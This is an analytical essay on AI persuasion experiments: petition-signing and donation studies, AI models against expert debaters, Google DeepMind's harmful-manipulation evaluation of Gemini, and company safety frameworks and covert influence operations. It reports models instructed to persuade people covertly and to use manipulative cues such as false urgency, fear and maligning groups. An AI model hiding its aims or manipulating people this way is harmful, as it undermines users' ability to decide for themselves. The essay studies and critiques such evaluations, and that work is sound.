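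Each participant first rated a real petition, and the organisation behind it, on seven-point scales. Each experiment used eight petitions. One in the first experiment came from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and others called for proportional representation, better treatment of mother pigs and limits on facial recognition. The participant then had a text chat with an AI model for about seven minutes. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, were instructed to persuade the person to sign without revealing this aim. A control group, about one participant in five, instead chatted with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

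After the conversation, the researchers asked everyone, including the control group, whether they wanted to sign. To sign, participants had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and click a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. At the end, the researchers explained the study to everyone.

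Unlike Project Revere, this study needed a control group, because people might well sign a petition against child poverty without any persuasion. Participants whom the AI tried to persuade were more likely to sign than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The persuasion rate must be higher than these figures, because some people would have signed anyway. For example, if 20% of the control group had signed in the second experiment (an invented figure), the persuasion rate would be 19.7 / 0.80, or about 25%. Armies almost never had data this clean. Few participants dropped out after random assignment (4.0% and 2.9%), and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between conditions.

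The second experiment's better strategies can't fully explain the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points. Both experiments included the same instruction to give information about the issue, and that instruction raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16.2 in the second. The newer models, two different petitions or the different mix of participants may explain some of the increase.

The control group also leaves open why the conversation worked. People in the treatment group spent seven minutes thinking about the petition, while those in the control group thought about sweeteners. A third group could have read about the petition for as long as the others chatted. The 2025 attitude study included a similar comparison and found that conversations moved people 41% to 52% further than a 200-word AI-written message. The petition experiments did not, so a decent leaflet might have produced some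 of the 19.7-point effect if people had been made to read it.

Some participants may also have signed out of courtesy, because refusing can feel awkward after agreeing with a polite chatbot for seven minutes. A signature given for that reason is still an action, which makes it much better evidence than a prisoner's polite answer. But people who aren't being paid to take part in a study might find it easier to walk away from a chatbot.

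### Smaller effects on money

The conversations also affected what people did with money, though usually by less.

| What participants did | What it cost them | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition, first experiment | Name, email address and future emails | +12.8 pp |
| Signed the petition, second experiment | The same | +19.7 pp |
| Left charity money with the petition's organisation instead of switching it to another charity | Nothing | +11.3 pp |
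| Gave 25 pence of charity money to the organisation, second experiment | Nothing | +6.1 pp |
| Gave the organisation part of their own bonus | Money | +4.9 pp of the bonus, about 8 pence |
| Clicked up to 100 times to raise 3 pence a click | Effort | +2.3 clicks, about 7 pence |

The bonuses ranged from 50 pence to £4. Among people with £2 or £4 to give away, the conversation raised donations by 12 pence. The effect on clicking is no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition is excluded.

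The table suggests that persuasion weakens as the act demands more of people, which would make it harder to extrapolate from petitions to surrender. But the models were mainly trying to get signatures, so some of the drop may have occurred because they hardly asked for the other acts. To show how quickly the response falls, an experiment would need to have the AI ask for each act separately and vary how much it demands.

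### Eight ways of asking

In the second experiment the researchers gave about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies, which they took from earlier research on persuasion.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | +23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
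| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting not having acted | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Information about impact | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
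| Information about the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings | +16.2 pp |

All eight strategies worked, and the differences between them were fairly small but not all due to chance. If the strategies had been equally effective, the statistic that Hackenburg and colleagues used to compare them would have averaged about 7, but it was 22.4. This implies chance produced very roughly a third of the variation and real differences produced the rest. The combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over the runner-up could easily be luck, because the usual margin of error for a difference between two groups of 1,000 people can be as much as 4.4 points.

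The researchers suggest that getting people to talk to the AI at all may matter more than which technique it uses. Seven-minute conversations about plans, regrets or facts produced broadly similar results, so much of the effect may come from what the conversations had in common, such as bringing up the cause and asking for a signature.

### Attitude effects did not predict signing

The study's most important claim is that a conversation's effect on attitudes is a poor predictor of its effect on action. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model and instructions, and calculated how much each one raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. It would have been close to 1 if the combinations that changed attitudes most had also produced the most signatures. Across the eight strategies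 in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

Taken alone, these two correlations are weak evidence because they are based on only 15 and eight points. By the usual calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The results are therefore consistent with a true relationship that is moderately strong in the first case and very strong in the second.

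The first experiment also had only about 430 people per combination, so chance alone could move each combination's signing rate up or down by almost 5 points. If the real differences between combinations were only 2 or 3 points, this noise would mostly hide them and tend to pull any correlation with attitudes towards zero.

The correlation also describes differences between persuasive conversations. On average, these conversations raised both support and signing compared with the neutral chats. Someone who measured only attitudes would therefore have correctly concluded that talking to the AI has an effect, but might have picked the wrong chatbot as the most effective. The result is also based on group averages, so individuals who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign than those who didn't.

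The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, while a random mix of other persuasive instructions raised it by 0.07. Signing rose by about 12 percentage points with the facts and 13 with the other instructions. Each group had around 2,100 people, so the facts are unlikely to have had a true advantage of more than about 3 points in signing. In the second experiment, information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

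Participants also rated how much they had learned. In the first experiment, conversations that people said they learned more from changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation between learning and signing was −0.15. The confidence intervals, about 0.65 to 0.96 and about −0.6 to 0.4, don't overlap even with only 15 combinations. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the first experiment, but they preregistered it for the second and found almost the same correlations, 0.85 and −0.16. With only eight strategies in the second experiment, the intervals are wide enough to overlap.

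So there is good reason to think that facts change minds more than they produce signatures, much as the US Army's films taught recruits about the war without making them keener to fight. It is less clear that attitudes and action are unrelated in general. The 2025 studies' advice on how to make an AI persuasive may therefore not carry over to behaviour, and their finding about facts is most in doubt.

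In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found another gap between belief and behaviour. They had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, the models' arguments against a theory had a large effect on the posts, while their arguments for it had little. People may entertain a conspiracy theory in private but not want to be seen repeating it. Because the posts were mock ones, they are weaker evidence about behaviour than a signed petition.

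### Supporters and opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations affected signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, but affected attitudes mainly among everyone else. They counted participants as supporters if they had rated their support above 5 on a seven-point scale before the conversation.

This could produce a low correlation between the two effects even without anything unusual in anyone's psychology. In an invented group of 500 supporters and 500 doubters, one chatbot raises the doubters' support by a full point on the seven-point scale, but gets only 20 more of them to sign, along with 40 more supporters. Average support rises by half a point and signing by 6 percentage points. A second chatbot changes nobody's mind, but gets 100 more supporters to sign, so signing rises by 10 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at attitudes would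 choose the first chatbot, even though the second gets more signatures.

The researchers checked whether supporters were already so near the top of the scale that they had no room to move up, and concluded that this did not account for the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so it would be good to see another team predict the result in advance and replicate it. But the pattern makes sense. A supporter only needs to be asked, whereas a doubter has to change her mind before she will sign, and seven minutes may be enough to make her less hostile but not enough to persuade her to sign.

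The Army's analysts in Korea had reached a similar conclusion about leaflets and surrender but could not test it. The petition researchers measured each person's disposition beforehand and had a control group for each kind of person, so they could see whose behaviour the message changed.

The petition results suggest that the election experiments could have missed an effect on supporters, although petitions can't show how large that effect would have been at the polls. Vargiu and Nai report that Lin's chatbots were better at persuading people who opposed a candidate than at mobilising that candidate's supporters. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) likewise says that supporters' views strengthened only slightly. But mobilising supporters means getting them to vote, and a rating of the candidates is a poor measure of that. A woman who already prefers Harris by 95 points to 5 can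 hardly prefer her more, but she may still need persuading to vote.

### Debaters and canvassers

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders by matching each participant with one or the other, without telling them which. The results here come from the June 2026 version of the paper, which the researchers revised and retitled in November. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant chatted by text about one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the pension age, usually for about 14 minutes. The table gives the shift in attitudes relative to a neutral chat, again in points out of 100.

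| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had a fair chance in most respects. The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which questions to argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a £1,000 top prize and a bonus for each conversation. Before the second round, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their 1-point improvement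 could have been due to chance. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI normally replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to type 54. When the researchers shortened the AI's messages to about 51 words and made it take about 92 seconds to send each one, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

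This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage came from writing more and faster, rather than from unusual insight into what people want to hear. It is weaker evidence that facts were responsible, because the limits changed message length, waiting time and the number of claims together, and participants also found the slower AI more human and less enjoyable. The advantage still matters in practice, since nobody using a chatbot to win votes has a reason to slow it down.

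### A one-pound donation

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI also had an advantage in getting people to act. This needed testing because the AI had won the earlier contests by using facts, and facts had done little to increase signatures.

The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a neutral subject. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, one of the eight strategies from the petition study. After the chat, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

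People who had talked to the AI gave an average of 17.2 pence more than the control group (95% interval 11.3 to 23.1), and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more (0 to 12.8). The direct comparison is the most precise estimate, with the AI group giving 10.8 pence more than the canvasser group (6.4 to 15.1).

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as nearly three times as effective, which is correct for the averages (17.2 / 6.4 is 2.7). The evidence that the AI raised more money is good, but "nearly three times" is best treated as a rough guess. The ratio is much less certain than the difference because the canvassers' own effect isn't known very precisely. A lead of 10.8 pence would make the AI less than twice as effective if the canvassers really raised 12 pence a head, but almost 12 times as effective if they really raised 1 penny.

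The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. The 12.9 pence figure is a mild case of selection on the outcome, because it compares only donors and the AI may have attracted a different kind of donor. The 10.8 pence figure, which covers everyone, including those who gave nothing, is more reliable.

It isn't clear why the AI did better. Afterwards, participants rated their partner on seven things that might have led them to give, such as arousing emotion or getting them to make a plan. They rated the AI higher on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI was better in many ways at once, but people who enjoyed the conversation may equally have given it high marks for everything. The researchers did not slow the AI down in this experiment,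 so we can't tell whether it would then have tied with the canvassers on donations, as it did with the debaters on attitudes.

The canvassers were also used to talking to people for a living, and here they had to type. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans might do better by voice, on video or face to face, although they cite studies in which video added little to political messages. The experiment shows that an AI can beat professional fundraisers in a text chat, but a charity deciding whether to replace its doorstep canvassers would need a different experiment.

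Both 2026 papers acknowledge two other limits. First, the researchers paid participants to have the conversations, and that kind of attention is much harder to get outside a study, as Simon (2026) also stresses in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Second, the acts required little of participants. They could give Save the Children at most a pound, which the researchers had just handed them, while the firm's real donors had given an average of about £36.50 of their own money.

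## Google DeepMind's test for harmful manipulation

The petition and donation experiments measured whether an AI could get people to act, but not whether it used fair means. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know both, because a model that persuades people with good arguments poses a different problem from one that frightens or misleads them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

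### Manipulation and honest persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues count any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour as persuasion. Rational persuasion is open about its aim and offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can weigh. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A chatbot uses rational persuasion when it tells a saver that a fund could lose a quarter of its value in a bad year, but it manipulates her if it falsely tells her that the offer closes tonight, even if the fund would suit her.

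Someone manipulated into investing in a fund might still make money, so the researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and by the researchers' definition manipulation always causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and leaves the person worse off. The researchers estimated process harm by measuring propensity, or how often the model used manipulative techniques, and outcome harm by measuring efficacy, or how much people's beliefs and actions changed.

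### Three tasks with invented stakes

Each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards, while the others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had instructions to argue for one side without revealing its goal. For half of those who talked to Gemini, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative techniques (the "manipulation group"). For the other half, they gave it only the covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone (the "covert-goal group"). Afterwards, all participants gave their view again and faced two choices, one free and one that would cost them part of a bonus.

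- **Policy:** People considered a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies. They could say they were willing to sign a petition anonymously, and could give part of a £3 bonus to a civic organisation.
- **Finance:** They divided an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. They could ask to discuss the plan with a financial adviser, and could stake an extra £1 on it.
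- **Health:** They chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and the other safer. They could ask to consult a health adviser, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

American and Indian participants received equivalent versions in their own currencies. The researchers invented the organisations, funds and supplements, and told participants this at the end. Until then, they stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look up the charity.

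### Where people acted

The table gives the share of people who did each thing, calculated from the study's counts, and the odds ratios from its appendices. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Task and outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Manipulation | Odds ratio, covert goal | Odds ratio, manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
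| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39* | 1.46* |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83* | 2.10* |
| Policy: willing to sign | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25* | 1.34* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53* | 4.76* |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05* | 3.44* |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 | 1.20 |
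| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38* | 1.52* |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73* | 1.04 |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42* |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, where the odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. In the finance task, 713 people in the manipulation group staked some of their bonus and 431 did not, so the odds were 1.654. In the card group the numbers were 531 and 489, so the odds were 1.086. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.52. The share of people who staked some of their bonus was 62% in the manipulation group and 52% in the card group, so the ratio does not mean that 52% more people did so.

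Conversations with Gemini made people more willing to sign a petition and to stake a bonus, but had no significant effect on donations or on requests for a financial adviser. In the health task, the only significant differences were in belief. In one of these, Gemini, when given only a covert goal, strengthened people's views less often than the cards did.

The donation result is not marked as statistically significant, but a small effect still seems more likely than none. The two AI groups donated at almost the same rate, and their combined rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than the card group's, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 4.9. This is weak evidence because it comes from combining the groups after seeing the results.

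The belief measures are also cruder than the 0–100 scale they are based on. Someone who moved from 49 to 51 counted as having changed sides. A view counted as strengthened only if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement, so going from 90 to 95 counted but going from 55 to 75 did not.

### A baseline that persuades

Because the cards also argued for one side, Akbulut and colleagues could roughly estimate how much a conversation adds to written arguments, which was not possible in the petition experiments. But every participant received either cards or a conversation, so they could not tell how much the cards had persuaded people. If the cards persuaded people at all, the odds ratios understate the full effect of talking to Gemini.

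The comparison between tasks depends heavily on the cards. The researchers conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But among people who started neutral or on its side, Gemini strengthened the views of 59% in health when told to manipulate, compared with 49% in finance. The odds ratio is much higher in finance because the cards there strengthened only 17% of views, while the health cards strengthened 58%. The researchers acknowledge that the health cards, which gave reviews from a supposed focus group, may have appealed to people more than the finance cards, which gave analysts' opinions. Gemini did do best in finance at getting people to change sides, which gives the conclusion some support. But if a company used the odds ratios to rank dangers, the ranking would partly reflect how persuasive the cards were.

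### What the acts measured

In the policy task, everyone saw a petition that matched their own final view, but the researchers counted only signatures for the side that the cards or Gemini had argued for. People who switched to that side therefore became eligible to be counted. If everyone who started on that side stayed there, about 77% of the manipulation group ended on it, compared with 69% of the card group. In both groups, roughly half of these people were willing to sign. On that assumption, about 4 points of the nearly 7-point rise came from people changing sides, and the rest from greater willingness to sign among those who agreed. Showing everyone the same petition, as the British experiments did, is a better test of whether a conversation moves people to act.

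A different problem with the finance result is that it can't show that anyone who staked the £1 bonus was worse off for having talked to Gemini. Participants staked the bonus on their own plan, and the published definition doesn't require that plan to follow Gemini's advice. The stake was also a reasonable bet. The pound would double, stay the same or halve, so it would return about £1.17 on average if these outcomes were equally likely. The conversation may have manipulated people into taking a risk, but it may equally have helped them understand the task or made them more confident in their plan.

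The invented charities and supplements could also have biased the results. Paid online participants have reason to suspect that an unfamiliar charity in an experiment isn't real, and those who do may keep their money whatever the chatbot tells them. That would make the effects on behaviour look smaller. The small stakes, like those in the British experiments, could have made them look larger. The researchers couldn't ethically cause real harm, but they could have offered a real charity, as in the Save the Children experiment.

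### Did manipulation work better than argument?

Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative techniques, which they call cues, in Gemini's replies: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, encouraging people to doubt their surroundings, and encouraging them to doubt their own perception. In the policy task, 30.3% of the replies contained at least one cue when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

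More than tripling the manipulative cues made little difference to what people did. In the manipulation group, 40% were willing to sign a petition, compared with 39% in the covert-goal group, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval about −2.4 to 5.5). Someone who judged the two versions of Gemini only by their effect on signatures would have rated them about equally dangerous.

The instruction to manipulate significantly affected beliefs in the other two tasks. Compared with the covert-goal group, it strengthened more views in finance (49% against 42%) and health (59% against 50%), and in health it also persuaded more people to change sides (55% against 41%). It had no significant effect on any of the acts in any task. The researchers had checked their method of counting cues only on policy conversations and did not use it for finance or health, so it is unclear whether the cues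 caused these changes in belief. In the health task, people rated Gemini's knowledge at 3.32 out of 5 in the manipulation group and 2.78 in the covert-goal group, so the instructions may simply have led it to give better answers.

In the policy task, people were less likely to move towards Gemini's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These correlations don't show which cues work, because the researchers didn't assign the cues at random. Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, just as an army might drop more leaflets on units that refuse to surrender.

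The main weakness is that the outcomes don't distinguish manipulation from honest argument. A person who changed her mind because of a good reason counts the same as one who changed hers because of a scare. The researchers recognise this and call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Comparison with the covert-goal group doesn't solve the problem, because Gemini hid its aim from these people too, and the researchers define rational persuasion as having transparent goals. They needed another group in which Gemini argued honestly for the same side and told people it was doing so. The difference in behaviour between that group and the manipulation group would be a much better estimate of what manipulation adds.

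### Who counts the cues?

A language model, used as a judge, decided which replies were manipulative. Its verdicts matched those of outside experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set, made up largely of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its verdicts matched those of human raters only 57.3% of the time.

Experts then labelled a small number of the hard cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.15 between the experts and the model, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. The safer conclusion is that nobody agreed much about the hard cases, although the researchers take this as a sign that the model has a more stable grasp of manipulation than laypeople do. The same judge rated both versions of Gemini, so the large gap between 30.3%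 and 8.8% is probably real, but neither figure is precise.

### Simulated users

Counting cues doesn't require human participants, so developers often test models on fixed questions or on conversations with an AI that simulates a user. These tests are cheap and safe, and companies can use them to compare many versions of a model. Akbulut and colleagues ran one using simulated participants with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to advice.

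With simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 22.3% when it had only a covert goal, about twice the rates with real people. The researchers think the rates differ because simulated people behave differently in conversation. They also note that they could prompt Gemini to be more adversarial when no real person would see its replies, which might explain some of the gap. The simulation ranked the two conditions correctly but overstated the rates, so a developer could use it to compare versions of a model but shouldn't assume that real users would encounter manipulation as often.

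The simulation, unlike the human study, also tested Gemini with instructions to help someone reach a decision and no side to argue for. Cues appeared in only 1.9% of these replies. This suggests that a covert goal by itself makes manipulation more likely, even when the instructions forbid deception.

A simulated user is much less informative about efficacy. It has no savings or vote, and when it agrees to donate in a conversation, nobody gives up any money. Akbulut and colleagues make the same objection to benchmarks in general, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes her view. Developers could test how well simulations predict behaviour by running the same conversations with people, but they would have to repeat the test for new models and new groups of users.

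### Differences between countries

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons of beliefs and acts, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an act, both in principle and with money, but their views strengthened less often.

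Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. That is sensible, but these comparisons between countries are poor evidence for it because they combine all participants from a country, including those who only read cards. Indians in the study signed and paid more often, but this doesn't show that Gemini influenced them more. If 20% of people in one country donated after reading cards and 25% after talking to an AI, and the figures in another country were 40% and 45%, donation rates would differ greatly between the countries, but the AI's effect would be 5 percentage points in both. The researchers had the data to compare the AI's effect across countries, which would have been more useful.

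### How Google uses the results

Google's safety framework commits the company to extra precautions when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a representative saying that the company's new tests included human participants. Under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory.

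This definition fits the experiments well, since they measured both beliefs and behaviour. Google also defines added harm relative to a world without generative AI, and the cards are a rough version of that world. But the framework gives no number for a substantial change. In the experiments' clearest effect on money, about ten more people in every hundred staked up to a pound on a reasonable bet. Google has to judge what that result implies about severe harm.

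The framework gives Google a lot of discretion in that decision. Google sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level, and when a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the dangerous level. If they judge that the model is still far off and the risks are acceptable, they may respond by updating the threshold. Google can publicly release a model that reaches the dangerous level only after an internal body has approved a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. That body can consider whether other companies' models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards.

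frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The criticism is especially apt for manipulation, where so much depends on interpretation. Wartime propagandists had an interest in finding large effects, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding small ones. To their credit, Akbulut and colleagues published enough of their counts for outsiders to check the results. Google could go further by announcing before each test how large an effect on behaviour would set off the alert. (How much access outside evaluators should get is a separate question.)

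### The EU Code and the other developers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models who follow the Code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must run state-of-the-art evaluations and define measurable levels of risk in advance, so that they can't loosen their standards just before a release. However, they choose the levels themselves and only have to publish summaries under limited conditions.

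CSET lists benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and studies with human participants as examples of suitable evaluations. A developer could therefore probably follow the Code without measuring anyone's behaviour. The Act itself, by contrast, bans certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. No ethical experiment can produce such harm, so regulators will have to infer it from milder effects or find it in real use.

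The most serious level of persuasion risk in OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework referred directly to behaviour. It required content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief they would otherwise resist, as quoted in Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

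Harmful manipulation does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published that month to meet legal requirements and as the public summary of its policy under the EU Code. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with many of the risks better than evaluations before release. This approach is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for measurable levels set in advance, unless OpenAI has some that it hasn't published.

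OpenAI's argument has some merit. An influence operation needs accounts, an audience and time, none of which a ten-minute test provides. Fortune (2025) also quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggesting that OpenAI may now treat persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory matter. But monitoring begins only once people are already exposed, and it shows OpenAI what users asked for and what the model wrote, not whether readers changed their behaviour. Testing and monitoring work better together. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Commission's AI Office, at a meeting in July 2026, discussed using information about real-world use to complement pre-release tests.

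Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also addresses manipulation in a document for regulators rather than in its main voluntary policy. According to Anthropic (2026), the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, while its tiered Frontier Compliance Framework covers harmful manipulation.

Anthropic's published tests rely on simulations. In one, a simulated bad actor seeks help with an influence operation over a multi-turn conversation. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. This test measures how readily the models assist manipulation, not how well the manipulation would work. hugobowne's *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes a more demanding test, in which the model runs a whole campaign on an imitation social media platform with moderators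 and opponents. For this test, Anthropic uses a version of the model with less safety training, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

On the campaign test, this version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the targets were simulated and that the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top to be distinguished. Both are good reasons to doubt that the score shows how many real people such a campaign would sway. Anthropic could learn more by running an experiment with human participants, as Google did, but the EU Code doesn't appear to require this.

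## Covert AI influence campaigns and slow persuasion

In the petition and manipulation experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. The operators of a covert campaign have to find their own audience, and they don't publish their results. Outsiders learn about these campaigns mainly from AI companies, which can see what operators typed into a chatbot, and from researchers who collect what the operators posted.

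### Two campaigns that used ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported that the company had banned the accounts behind two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators appear to have controlled a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. They mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for and produced much of its published research themselves.

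The Russians also spread fakes. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes an audio clip in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another clip, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it.

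The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and offered their articles on the US-Iran war to news sites. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions on social media.

OpenAI therefore had counts of articles and outlets, some evidence of engagement, and a list of fact-checks and official denials. It had no measure of how many people believed the stories or acted on them. A denial shows that officials were worried, but not that anyone in La Paz believed the clip. German threats against soldiers who kept leaflets likewise showed that their commanders were worried.

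The water story could have had a visible effect, because people who expect the taps to run dry fill containers and buy bottled water. Analysts could have compared hourly water use in La Paz before and after the clip appeared. They would have needed to allow for the protests, which might have led people to stock up anyway.

The Russian operators left their own account of the campaign. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. In these reports they took credit for getting false stories into the news, a kind of claim OpenAI could check against published articles. But they had the same reason to exaggerate as any propagandist whose budget is at stake, so any claim they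 made about changing minds would be very weak evidence.

It is also unclear how much of the result was due to AI. The relevant comparison is with the campaign the same Russians would have run without ChatGPT. They used it to write reports and make fake leaked documents, but they could have hired local researchers and invented a director without it.

### Rating a campaign by its spread

OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 out of 6 for impact and the Iranian one 4. The ratings use a scale that Nimmo published in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator. He wanted a quick way to compare campaigns using only evidence that outsiders can observe, since they seldom know what a campaign is trying to achieve.

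| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

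The Breakout Scale helps decide which campaigns need attention first, but its first five categories describe who passed a message on, not how it affected them. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. In military terms, the scale falls between a measure of performance and a measure of effectiveness. It goes beyond counting posts, but even a politician who repeats a story to ridicule it gives it a bigger audience.

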